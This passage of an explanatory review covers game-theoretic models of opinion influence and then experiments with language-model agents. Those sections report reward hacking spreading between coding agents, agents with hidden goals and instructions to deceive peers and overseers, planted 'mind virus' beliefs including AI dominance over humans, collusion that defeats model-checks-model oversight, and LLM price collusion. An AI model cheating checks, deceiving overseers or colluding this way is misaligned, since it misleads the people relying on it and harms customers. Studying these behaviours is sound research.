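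An outsider now has to choose between spreading his opinion further and undoing what his opponent has just done. Mandel and Venel show that he should concentrate on undoing his opponent's work in highly symmetric networks, but target influential members regardless of their current opinions in very hierarchical ones. If both outsiders have the same small influence and all members are equally easy to influence, the best target is the member with the highest *eigenvector centrality*, which here means the one whose starting opinion would count most in a DeGroot consensus. In French's row of three, that is the middle person, with a weight of 3/7.

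Some networks have an equilibrium without randomisation only when outsiders can change their targets, because a changing plan is harder to counter. Such equilibria are also easier to find if outsiders can influence only the starting opinions. *Strategic Seeding of Rival Opinions* (2016) proves that its model always has at least one if the members end up in agreement.

In *Multiagent Social Influence*, Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025) allow any number of outsiders, each of whom divides a budget among the members. If only one outsider targets a member, spending 1 unit gives that outsider half of the member's attention, but spending 2 units gives only two thirds. The best division is hard to compute because of these diminishing returns and because each outsider's spending weakens the effect of the others'. They prove that it is a *difference-of-convex* problem, a type for which specialised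 algorithms exist.

"Games of influence: strategic social influence on a trust network under incomplete information" introduces a method that repeatedly replaces the problem with a linear approximation. It came within 7% of a standard solver's results and was more than ten times as fast. In its solutions, spending per member was roughly equal except for the most central 10%, who received more. The method finds only a local optimum, so a player might still do better by dividing its spending very differently.

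### A designer who controls the information

Hoefer, Koglin and Tel (2025), in *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games*, study a designer who influences a Friedkin–Johnsen network through public announcements. The designer commits to a rule that gives the probability of each announcement in each possible state of the world. She then observes the true state and makes an announcement according to the rule. The members know the rule and the prior probabilities, so they update their inner opinions correctly after the announcement. They then influence one another as usual. Economists call this approach *Bayesian persuasion*.

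In the paper's example, a vendor's product is equally likely to be of low or high quality. Two customers have inner opinions of 0 and 0.3 if they know quality is low, and 1 and 0.7 if they know it is high. Each gives equal weight to their inner opinion and the other's expressed opinion, and buys if their final opinion is at least 0.6.

| The vendor's rule | Final opinions | Chance that both buy |
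|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0% |
| Always reveal the quality | 0.1 and 0.2 if low, 0.9 and 0.8 if high | 50% |
| Say "high" whenever quality is high, and half the time when it is low | 0.63 and 0.6 after "high", 0.1 and 0.2 after "low" | 75% |

The last rule is optimal. After hearing "high", the customers think there is a two-thirds chance that quality is high, which is just enough for the second customer to buy. The vendor splits the customers' beliefs as Aumann and Maschler's informed player does, and concavification gives the best split.

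Without the commitment, her announcements would be cheap talk, so she would say "high" whatever the quality, and neither customer would buy. The customers' influence on each other also helps her. If they ignored each other, the second customer would need a 75% chance of high quality before buying, and the vendor could sell to both only two thirds of the time.

For many other goals, the best rule is simpler. Hoefer and colleagues apply a known result about *convex* functions, whose value at the average of two points is never more than the average of their values at those points. A designer can minimise such a function by revealing nothing, or maximise it by revealing everything. Common measures of polarisation and disagreement are convex. In the example, the two customers agree perfectly if the vendor reveals nothing, but they learn nothing about the product.

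Goals that require opinions to fall within certain ranges, such as getting as many people as possible above 0.6, are harder. Hoefer and colleagues give a fast algorithm for cases with few possible states or few people. In general, a designer can work out the best rule for each of the n people separately and use whichever does best overall. This guarantees her at least 1/n of the best possible result, which is very little in a large network. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee substantially more in every case.

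### Effort to gain trust

The outsiders buy attention but don't change the members' trust in one another. In Förster, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), *Trust and Manipulation in Social Networks*, by contrast, members can make an effort to increase another member's trust in them. Members otherwise update their opinions by DeGroot averaging. An effort of α adds α to the weight that the target gives the manipulator, and the target's weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

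A single effort to gain someone's trust can connect groups that previously ignored each other. Suppose two groups have each reached a consensus of their own. If a member of the first group gains the trust of someone in the second, the second group gradually adopts the first group's opinion, because nobody in the first group listens to anyone in the second.

Manipulators gain influence over the group's long-run opinion. More surprisingly, Förster and colleagues find that the person they manipulate may gain influence too. Suppose the manager gives a weight of 0.5 to her own opinion, 0.4 to the lawyer's and 0.1 to the adviser's. The adviser divides his weight equally between himself and the manager, while the lawyer gives 0.9 to herself and 0.1 to the manager. If the adviser makes an effort of 1 towards the manager, their shares in the group's eventual consensus change as follows:

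| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 4% | 27% |
| Manager | 19% | 24% |
| Lawyer | 77% | 49% |

The manager now gives the lawyer less weight and the adviser more. The adviser listens to her much more than the lawyer does, so some of the influence she gives him comes back to her.

Manipulation can make the group's consensus either more or less accurate. If the members' starting opinions are independent, unbiased estimates of a true value, each member's ideal share of influence is inversely proportional to the variance of their error. Manipulation helps if it moves the shares closer to this ideal. Suppose the adviser and the accountant each give the other a weight of 0.2, so they have equal shares. An effort of 1 by the adviser then raises his share to 75%.

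| Error variance (adviser, accountant) | Adviser's ideal share | Expected squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 3 and 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 1.75 |

In the middle row, the adviser is better informed and should have more influence, but he gains too much. This fits the finding by Förster and colleagues that manipulation reduces misinformation if the manipulator's ability is weak and influence moves from people who had too much for the quality of their information to people who had too little.

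### Losing a listener

An influencer can also lose trust. *A Study of Three Influencer Archetypes for the Control of Opinion Spread* (2024) simulates a network in which ties form and break, and people are more likely to break ties with someone whose opinion is far from theirs. Its strategic influencer can show a different opinion from the one it wants others to adopt. A heavy-handed influencer shows an opinion close to its goal and risks losing listeners who hold distant opinions, while a gentle one stays close to those listeners' opinions, which preserves the ties but moves people less towards the goal. If listeners can leave, a speaker who exaggerates in the way Munif and colleagues derived for permanent ties could lose his audience.

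In *Opinion Diffusion Software with Strategic Opinion Revelation and Unfriending* (Shepherd, Weaver and Goldsmith, 2020), agents have private yes-or-no opinions on several topics. In each round, an agent can reveal an opinion to a neighbour, cut the tie to that neighbour or do nothing. An agent can reveal an opinion to one neighbour and hide it from another, which is not possible in a game of influence. If two agents cut their tie and the software later reconnects them, all their opinions are hidden from each other again.

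The order in which an agent reveals its opinions can affect whether it keeps a tie. In the standard setting, agents who like agreement usually cut a tie if they disagree with the neighbour on more than half of the topics the neighbour has revealed. If the adviser starts with the one topic on which he and the manager disagree, she will probably cut the tie. If he first reveals two opinions that she shares, he can reveal the third without losing the tie.

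To study how ties change, Shepherd and colleagues made all opinions visible, so the published experiments don't test such tactics. They simulated networks of 75 agents with opinions on four topics. When all the agents liked agreement, they nearly always formed either one fully connected group with a single set of opinions or two separate groups with different ones.

Other runs added agents who sought disagreement and agents who wanted an even mix of agreement and disagreement. The agents who wanted a mix usually left first, and then the other groups separated. They held the network together for longer when they were harder to persuade, considering a change of opinion only if about three quarters of their neighbours disagreed. Shepherd and colleagues ran only ten simulations for each combination of agent types in their main comparison, and they mostly describe typical outcomes instead of reporting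 how often each occurred.

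## How opinions spread and are manipulated among AI agents

In the models described so far, researchers wrote the rule by which agents change their minds. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read a prompt (their instructions) and messages from other agents, then reply or use software tools. Nobody writes a rule for how these agents change their minds, so experimenters have to measure how they respond to one another.

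Most parts of a game of influence have a counterpart in a group of such agents.

| Game of influence | Group of language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Private opinion | the answer an agent gives when asked in private |
| Public opinion | what it posts where others can read it |
| Trust network | who reads whose messages, and how much weight they carry |
| Update rule | a pattern that experimenters measure |
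| Goal | an instruction in the prompt, if there is one |

The influence games in *Games of influence* match groups of AI agents only loosely in several respects. Many groups consist of copies of one AI model, which can agree without influencing one another. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 copies of a model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Someone who saw only the names might conclude that the agents had copied each other.

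Trust is also easy to change. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that models are more likely to choose an answer if its source has an authority label, whether the answer is right or wrong. An agent may read a message without giving it any weight, so *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the messages an agent can see from their influence on its beliefs.

Putting an opinion into words can also distort it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that every model tested distorts opinions differently. For example, the GPT models exaggerate in both directions, while a Llama model shifts every opinion downwards. Unlike people in the theory of exaggeration, these models overstate opinions without a motive.

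Finally, an agent may have no goal for what others believe. Opinions can still spread by *contagion*, but influence is strategic only if an agent chooses what to show in order to change another's opinion. Contagion and strategic influence can produce the same record of who changed their mind and when, so an experiment has to vary the agents' goals to tell them apart.

### Cheating that spreads without a persuader

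*Reward hacking* means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied its spread through 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing special code to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

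In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for several rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That comparison may overstate the neighbours' influence. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will cheat more often and also have more cheating neighbours. In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the agents saw. Adding one cheat labelled "accepted" to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 17% to 58% for another, gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test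 in all 84 cases.

The cheating spread by contagion, since the planted cheater had no goal of converting anyone. Active persuasion added nothing, as 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater also recommended its method in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. Agents could see how to cheat from the code itself, and they seem to have taken the "accepted" label as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

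Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks of 256 agents, 30% cheated after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12% did when they posted warnings. By staying silent, an honest agent therefore gives up something close to the veto that a silent influencer gives up under the unanimity rule. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, since 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. Vaid decided which agents would warn and which would stay silent, so the results don't show what the agents would have chosen.

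Agents sometimes choose to speak out. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and fake solutions spread through a shared library to the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes, messaged their peers and filed complaints, although no human had alerted them. This looks like strategic influence, but it is hard to tell what the messages achieved without a comparison group.

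In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents based on small open models could induce cheating in stronger commercial ones. Cheating could also bias the assignment of tasks towards the agents that cheated. A game of influence cannot represent this bias because its trust network is fixed.

### One against a majority

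The unanimity rule predicts that an agent always gives way when all its peers disagree with it, and never does when even one openly agrees. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a close test of both predictions. They gave 12 open models questions from nine sets of tasks, along with answers from seven peers who all made the same mistake. The models switched to the wrong answer only 13.3% of the time.

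In other runs, a sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, such as "Group Blue", and a label showed each peer's group. Some runs also included an ally who gave the correct answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over three kinds of group.

| Group of the mistaken majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
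| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct ally from the other group made the model more likely to follow the majority. By contrast, a single ally cut conformity among people from about 32% to 5.5% in Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. The unanimity rule's veto therefore describes Asch's participants better than it describes these models.

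Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. But a model that resists its peers may also be rejecting a correct answer. According to *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, models are more easily misled by peers who agree on a wrong answer than corrected by peers who agree on the right one.

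Some conformity has nothing to do with information. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), models voted on whether a room should display a banana or an apple. Each model's prompt gave it a preference and said that several colleagues preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often in a named ballot than in an anonymous one. A fifth, gpt-5.1, did so when the vote would also affect its evaluation. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both ballots, so the difference came from others being able to see how each model voted. The models adjusted the opinions they expressed to suit the group rather than to change anyone's mind.

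*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) measured agents' private and public opinions separately. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy such as a compulsory return to the office. The prompts told 16 of them that they privately opposed the policy, that others seemed to support it and that they wanted to fit in. These agents could state their opposition freely when asked in private, but in the discussion 64% to 94% of them, depending on the model, made only neutral or supportive statements. When YS removed the wish to fit in and the hint about others' views, the range was still 52% to 92%, so agents often hid their opposition even when the prompts gave them no reason to.

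YS then had one participant object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same way. This raised open opposition by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. These figures rely on counting keywords, a method that agreed with human judges 82% of the time on whether an agent had conformed. Agents that spoke in favour of a policy they privately opposed were also misreporting their opinions, which a game of influence doesn't allow.

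### Measuring the update rule

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured an update rule for yes-or-no choices directly. They took nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, showed an agent what everyone else in its group currently supported, and asked it to choose. Let m be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B. The probability that the agent chooses A is then close to

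P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h is its own preference for A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent chooses A 60% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6% of the time if 90% of the group supports B. A large group that starts with 90% support for B therefore moves to about 96% and can stay there for a long time, even though every member leans towards A. If h were 0.3, the group would move to a majority for A. De Marzo and colleagues call the first outcome collective misalignment, which here means only that the group has settled against its members' own leaning. With the model Gemma 3 27B, this outcome was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs.

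The share of peers that must disagree with an agent before it changes its stance varies widely. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) tested two models that are now older, and reports that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its stance only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini did so at about 40% to 50%.

Researchers have mostly tried to model opinions on a scale with the averaging rules of DeGroot and of Friedkin and Johnsen. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) finds a close fit for most of the language models it tests, but not for Mistral Large. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fits the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to ten rounds of discussion, but finds that the rule does less well at predicting later rounds from earlier ones.

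Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested which parts of these rules matter. They simulated discussions among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and added a default opinion b, which depends on the model and the topic:

xᵢ(t+1) = a Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + s xᵢ(0) + d b

The weights a, s and d add up to 1. Including the default opinion reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

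With the extra term, a group that already agrees can change its opinion without anyone persuading it, which neither the original averaging rules nor the unanimity rule allows. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, everyone starts at 0, the default is 0.5, and the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The group's opinion rises to 0.1 after one round and settles at 0.25. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) likewise finds that in some model families, opinions move outside the range in which they started.

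People and models can also differ in how much their peers influence them. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) fits a rule of the Friedkin–Johnsen type to discussions among people and among models, and finds that the models follow their peers more closely than people do. Soffer and colleagues' models conformed less than people, but those models answered once, without a discussion.

### Stubborn agents and their position

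Some experiments plant agents that never change their opinion. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name, gaining points if the names match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent games, but groups of 24 still settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest of the four models.

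The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. The range is wide partly because groups favour some names over others. This can happen even if individual agents have no preference at first, because of how they respond to early successes and failures.

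Any two agents could meet in that experiment. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the game on networks, using response patterns that earlier work had extracted from four models. One network had 10,000 agents. About half had four or five links, and a few had up to 100. When stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, they had to make up a median of 3% of the population to overturn a convention. They needed 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the positions with the fewest links.

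Hubs probably have this advantage because they take part in more games. In all three cases, the stubborn agents fill about 16% of the places in games, a figure calculated from the numbers of links that Passaro and colleagues report. An attacker that pays for each agent it controls should therefore choose hubs, but one that pays for each message would gain little from doing so.

Stubborn agents can change a group's opinion even after they leave. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of them to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion once they were removed. On a topic where the model had a stronger preference, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. The 35 agents made up 41% of the enlarged group, although De Marzo and colleagues write of "small numbers" of adversarial agents.

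*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports more reassuring results. In its pilot experiments with seven-agent networks, language-model agents performed well even when six of the seven were malicious, whereas traditional agents failed with more than two or three. These results may differ from those of the naming game because an agent can check some answers for itself, whereas a name is right only if others use it. Network shape still matters when there is a correct answer. In the fact-checking experiments of *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), centralised groups depended heavily on the competence of the agent at the hub. Densely linked groups agreed faster but could become confident in a wrong answer.

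The planted agents in the naming games and in De Marzo and colleagues' groups follow a script, so they don't choose what to show. Whoever places them makes any strategic choices, like the outsiders who choose targets in a DeGroot network.

### Agents with instructions to persuade

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six programmers a belief and the drive to spread it. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI should dominate humans. They counted another agent as infected if it advocated the belief in its own memory file. In one setup, the first agent could message all the others. In the other setup, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest.

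The belief spread much less in the second arrangement, usually because it didn't get past the agent in the middle. Ann had the same difficulty when she could reach Jesse only through Bob, because she could convince Bob but not make him speak. A mind virus is meant to solve this problem by making the wish to pass the belief on part of the belief. However, comparing the two arrangements doesn't test the effect of the network alone, because the researchers had developed the messages for the arrangement in which everyone was in reach. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) finds that agents in the middle of a chain can also strengthen a persuasive message, depending on the topic and on how they reason.

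A brief warning in the prompt made agents almost completely immune to mind viruses. Some models resisted the harmful beliefs even without a warning. For example, the belief in AI dominance spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

A rival persuader can also change which networks are easiest to sway. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes 4,400 simulated discussions on five networks taken from Twitter, with 18 to 42 agents each. When one agent argued for a policy, 69% to 83% of the others moved clearly towards it in the four sparser networks, but only 22% to 52% did in the densest one. When a second agent argued the opposite case, 49% to 68% moved towards the first persuader in the densest network, compared with 37% to 55% in the others. Density may not be the cause, because only one network was dense and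 the agents' starting opinions depended on their positions in the network.

The same experiments suggest that public posts are a poor indicator of whether an agent has been influenced. After each round, the researchers asked every agent for its opinion in a separate question. Agents whose answers had changed rarely mentioned the change in their posts.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates strategic influence from ordinary drift, by comparing agents instructed to influence another agent with agents that had no such instructions. In one setting, two AI agents worked as researchers on related problems and shared a forum. In some runs, one of them had a hidden goal of redirecting the other's work. In those runs, the other researcher changed direction more often, by 21 percentage points on average. The increase was over 62 points when both agents were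 Claude Sonnet 4.6, but small or undetectable when several other models were in the persuading role. A language model judged whether the researcher had changed direction, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

In another setting, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting. An agent that negotiated fairly got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs. With instructions to persuade, it got its preferred time in 36.3% of runs, but 34.9% ended with no meeting, often because it turned down a compromise. With instructions to deceive, it got its preferred time in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended with no meeting.

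Deception was also the most effective method when an agent sought approval from an overseer. Even agents told to persuade without lying made false claims in 57% of these conversations. The ban on lying therefore removes what seems to be the most effective way for current AI agents to influence each other.

Withholding information is a different skill, and there is less evidence about it. In the Chameleon game, players who share a secret try to identify an outsider without giving the secret away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) finds that language models identified the outsider but revealed so much about the secret that they lost. Newer models may be better at withholding information.

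Agents also withhold information without meaning to. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups based on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups based on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Some agents in the groups never mentioned the decisive facts, and others did not press them once the group had formed a view. An agent's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is deliberately hiding something.

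### Predictions without a test

Soffer and colleagues' results contradict the unanimity rule, and Passaro and colleagues' simulations support the idea that well-connected agents have more influence. The evidence on silence and on blocking by intermediaries is only partial, because no agent in those experiments stayed silent to steer someone else.

So the central idea of games of influence, that an agent will hide its opinion so that somebody else's can prevail, remains untested on AI agents. The contract example would make a simple experiment. One agent plays the manager and reads messages from an adviser and an accountant. The adviser believes the contract is unsafe, and can say so or post nothing. In half the runs, the adviser is told in its prompt that it will receive a commission if the manager signs. If the adviser is silent more often in those runs, its silence is strategic. Telling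 some managers about the commission would also show whether they draw conclusions from the adviser's silence.

The guarantee of lasting agreement with one's followers is also untested, and it may fail because it assumes that a follower adopts the only opinion it hears. Suppose opinions range from −1 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and a follower instead gives a weight of 0.4 to its adviser's opinion and 0.6 to its own default. If the adviser always says 1 and the default is −1, the follower's opinion stays at −0.2, however often the adviser speaks.

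These experiments also haven't checked whether AI agents reach the game's equilibria. Two agents who disagree and trust only each other can reach agreement only if exactly one of them speaks in some round. This could be difficult for copies of the same model, which tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another simultaneously. Two copies that spoke in the same rounds would keep swapping opinions, unless randomness in their replies made one of them stay silent while the other spoke.

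## Collusion: agreements about what to say and what to leave unsaid

*Collusion* is coordination that benefits the agents involved and harms others outside the arrangement. The adviser and the accountant collude if they agree to hide their doubts so that the manager hears only the lawyer and signs, which benefits them and harms her. Two agents who trust only each other can also arrange for one to speak while the other stays silent, but this is just coordination. It harms nobody, because both want to agree.

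Agents can also behave alike without any arrangement. If two petrol stations raise their prices because oil has become more expensive, each would have done so whatever the other did. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms never discuss prices, but each keeps its own high because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it doesn't. If the firms discuss keeping prices high, the collusion is *explicit*.

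Hammond and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that these definitions fit AI systems badly in some respects. It is hard to say that a simple pricing program intends anything, and the line between explicit and tacit collusion may blur when agents communicate in ways very different from ours. AI agents may have no rivalry to overcome, because they already share an aim that their operators don't want. Hammond and colleagues therefore define AI collusion broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They worry about it partly because many safety methods, such as having one model check another's work, rely on the models not cooperating. Operators want agents to cooperate on most other tasks, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* predicts that it will be difficult to balance this cooperation against the need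 to prevent collusion.

### A trade in silence

Agents in a game of influence can't lie, but they can collude by agreeing on what to leave unsaid. Suppose the manager is considering two contracts. Let p be "contract A is safe" and q be "contract B is safe". The adviser believes p and not q, the accountant believes q and not p, and the manager starts out believing neither. She trusts both men and follows the unanimity rule, while they trust nobody.

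The adviser promotes contract A. He gains 3 if the manager comes to believe p, and 1 if she shares his view that B is unsafe. The accountant promotes contract B, and his gains mirror the adviser's. Each always speaks in favour of his own contract, so his only decision is whether to object to the other's.

| | Accountant silent on A | Accountant objects to A |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser silent on B | 3 each | adviser 0, accountant 4 |
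| Adviser objects to B | adviser 4, accountant 0 | 1 each |

If each stays silent about the other's contract, the manager hears one favourable opinion on each and adopts both. If both object, she hears conflicting opinions and still thinks both contracts are unsafe. If only the adviser objects, she accepts A and rejects B, so he gets everything he wants.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, since each man gains 1 more by objecting, whatever the other does. The temptation to object comes entirely from the smaller gain. If each man cared only about his own contract, he would lose nothing by staying silent, and the pact would need no enforcement.

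In repeated games, players often enforce such a pact by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. That doesn't work here with only two contracts, even if the game goes on for ever and the gains recur in every round. If the adviser breaks the pact in the first round by objecting to B, the manager then believes p and not q. The accountant can retaliate by objecting to A, but the adviser still speaks in its favour, so the manager hears both sides and keeps her opinion. The adviser therefore gets 4 in every round. The accountant can foresee this, so he has no reason to stay silent.

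The pact can hold if there is always new business. Suppose each round brings two fresh contracts with the same pattern of opinions and gains, and the manager decides on them at the end of the round. A gain one round later counts for δ times as much as a gain now. Each man keeps the pact until somebody breaks it, and after that both object to everything. Economists call this a *grim trigger* strategy. Keeping the pact is at least as good as breaking it if

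3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the discounted value of getting 3 in every round, and the right side is that of getting 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so the pact holds if δ is at least ⅓. At δ = ½, the pact is worth 6 to each man and cheating is worth 5. At δ = 0.2, the pact is worth only 3.75 and cheating is worth 4.25.

The number δ can also stand for the chance that another pair of contracts will come along. If both men know which pair is the last, they have nothing to lose by objecting to it. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so the same reasoning applies there and in every earlier round, and the pact fails from the start.

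The threat behind this pact is credible, unlike the mad king's. Objecting is each man's best choice on any single pair, so neither hurts himself by carrying out the punishment. Even if both men object for only one round and then return to silence, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so the pact holds when δ is at least ½.

Nobody in this story says anything false or insincere, yet the manager signs two contracts, each considered unsafe by one of her trusted influencers. *Lying with Truths* (2026) studies a related attack on AI agents, in which colluders select and order true evidence so that their target believes something false.

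The example adds fresh issues, graded gains and discounting to the game that Grandi and colleagues defined.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Most of the evidence on collusion among AI agents is about prices. The usual benchmark is the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Sellers who jointly charge more than this all profit at their customers' expense.

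Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error what reward to expect from each action in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other punished it temporarily, and then both gradually returned to cooperation.

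Klein (2020), in *Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion*, describes a sizeable group of sceptics who thought the alarm was unwarranted, partly because such programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them.

Some evidence from real markets supports the opposite view. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, add that margins in the study rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the programs. That favours collusion over the simpler explanation that the programs are better at setting prices, because a better program should help a station whatever its rival uses.

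Language models can set prices as soon as they receive instructions, so training is no longer an obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods. Each agent saw both agents' past prices and its own sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not send messages.

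The market has the same structure as the trade in silence. With a unit cost of 1, the demand formula implies a price of about 1.47 if the two sellers compete and about 1.92 if they act as one. Each seller earns about 34 per period at the higher price and 22 under competition. A seller that undercuts alone can earn about 41, so a grim trigger would sustain the higher price if δ is at least about 0.4.

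Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually lead to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices than the second and to profits close to the highest possible. A shopkeeper choosing between them would have no reason to suspect that one leads to much higher prices. Asking the model would not reveal this either, since ChatGPT answered such a question by saying it would not help form a cartel.

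The agents also wrote plans for the next period. Of the 239 sentences in these plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are real but small compared with the 0.45 gap between the two benchmark prices.

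The evidence for actual punishment is weaker. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its next price by about 0.10 for each 1.00 drop in its rival's price. By this estimate, if a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.67, its rival would respond with a cut of less than 0.03, too little to make undercutting unprofitable. The estimate is an average over ordinary price movements, so the agents may respond more strongly to a large cut. But the agents seem to have kept prices high more because they expected retaliation than because they experienced it. Fish and colleagues obtained similar results with the much newer GPT-5.2.

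### Patience, information and numbers

If high prices depend on the threat of future punishment, they should fall when a seller does not care about the future. Keppo and colleagues tested this with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, using the prompt to set how far ahead each agent should look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| two patient agents | 22% |
| two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
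| one patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| three patient agents | 36% |
| four patient agents | 11% |
| five patient agents | 3% |

The result for two short-sighted agents matters most because it rules out that agents charge high prices simply because they can't find the competitive price. The 10% for a mixed pair is harder to explain. A grim-trigger agreement holds only if both sellers are patient, so one short-sighted seller should prevent collusion entirely, and the theory therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

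Limited data weakens collusion because a seller cannot punish a price cut it doesn't notice. The adviser and the accountant don't have this problem, since everyone in a game of influence sees whose opinions are visible. If the adviser could object to contract B in private, the accountant would see only that the manager had rejected it. He could still work out that the adviser had objected if the two of them were her only influencers, but not if a third person sometimes objected for honest reasons.

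Keppo and colleagues also paired a larger model with a smaller one. The price was still 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. But a language model paired with a Q-learning program stayed close to the competitive price.

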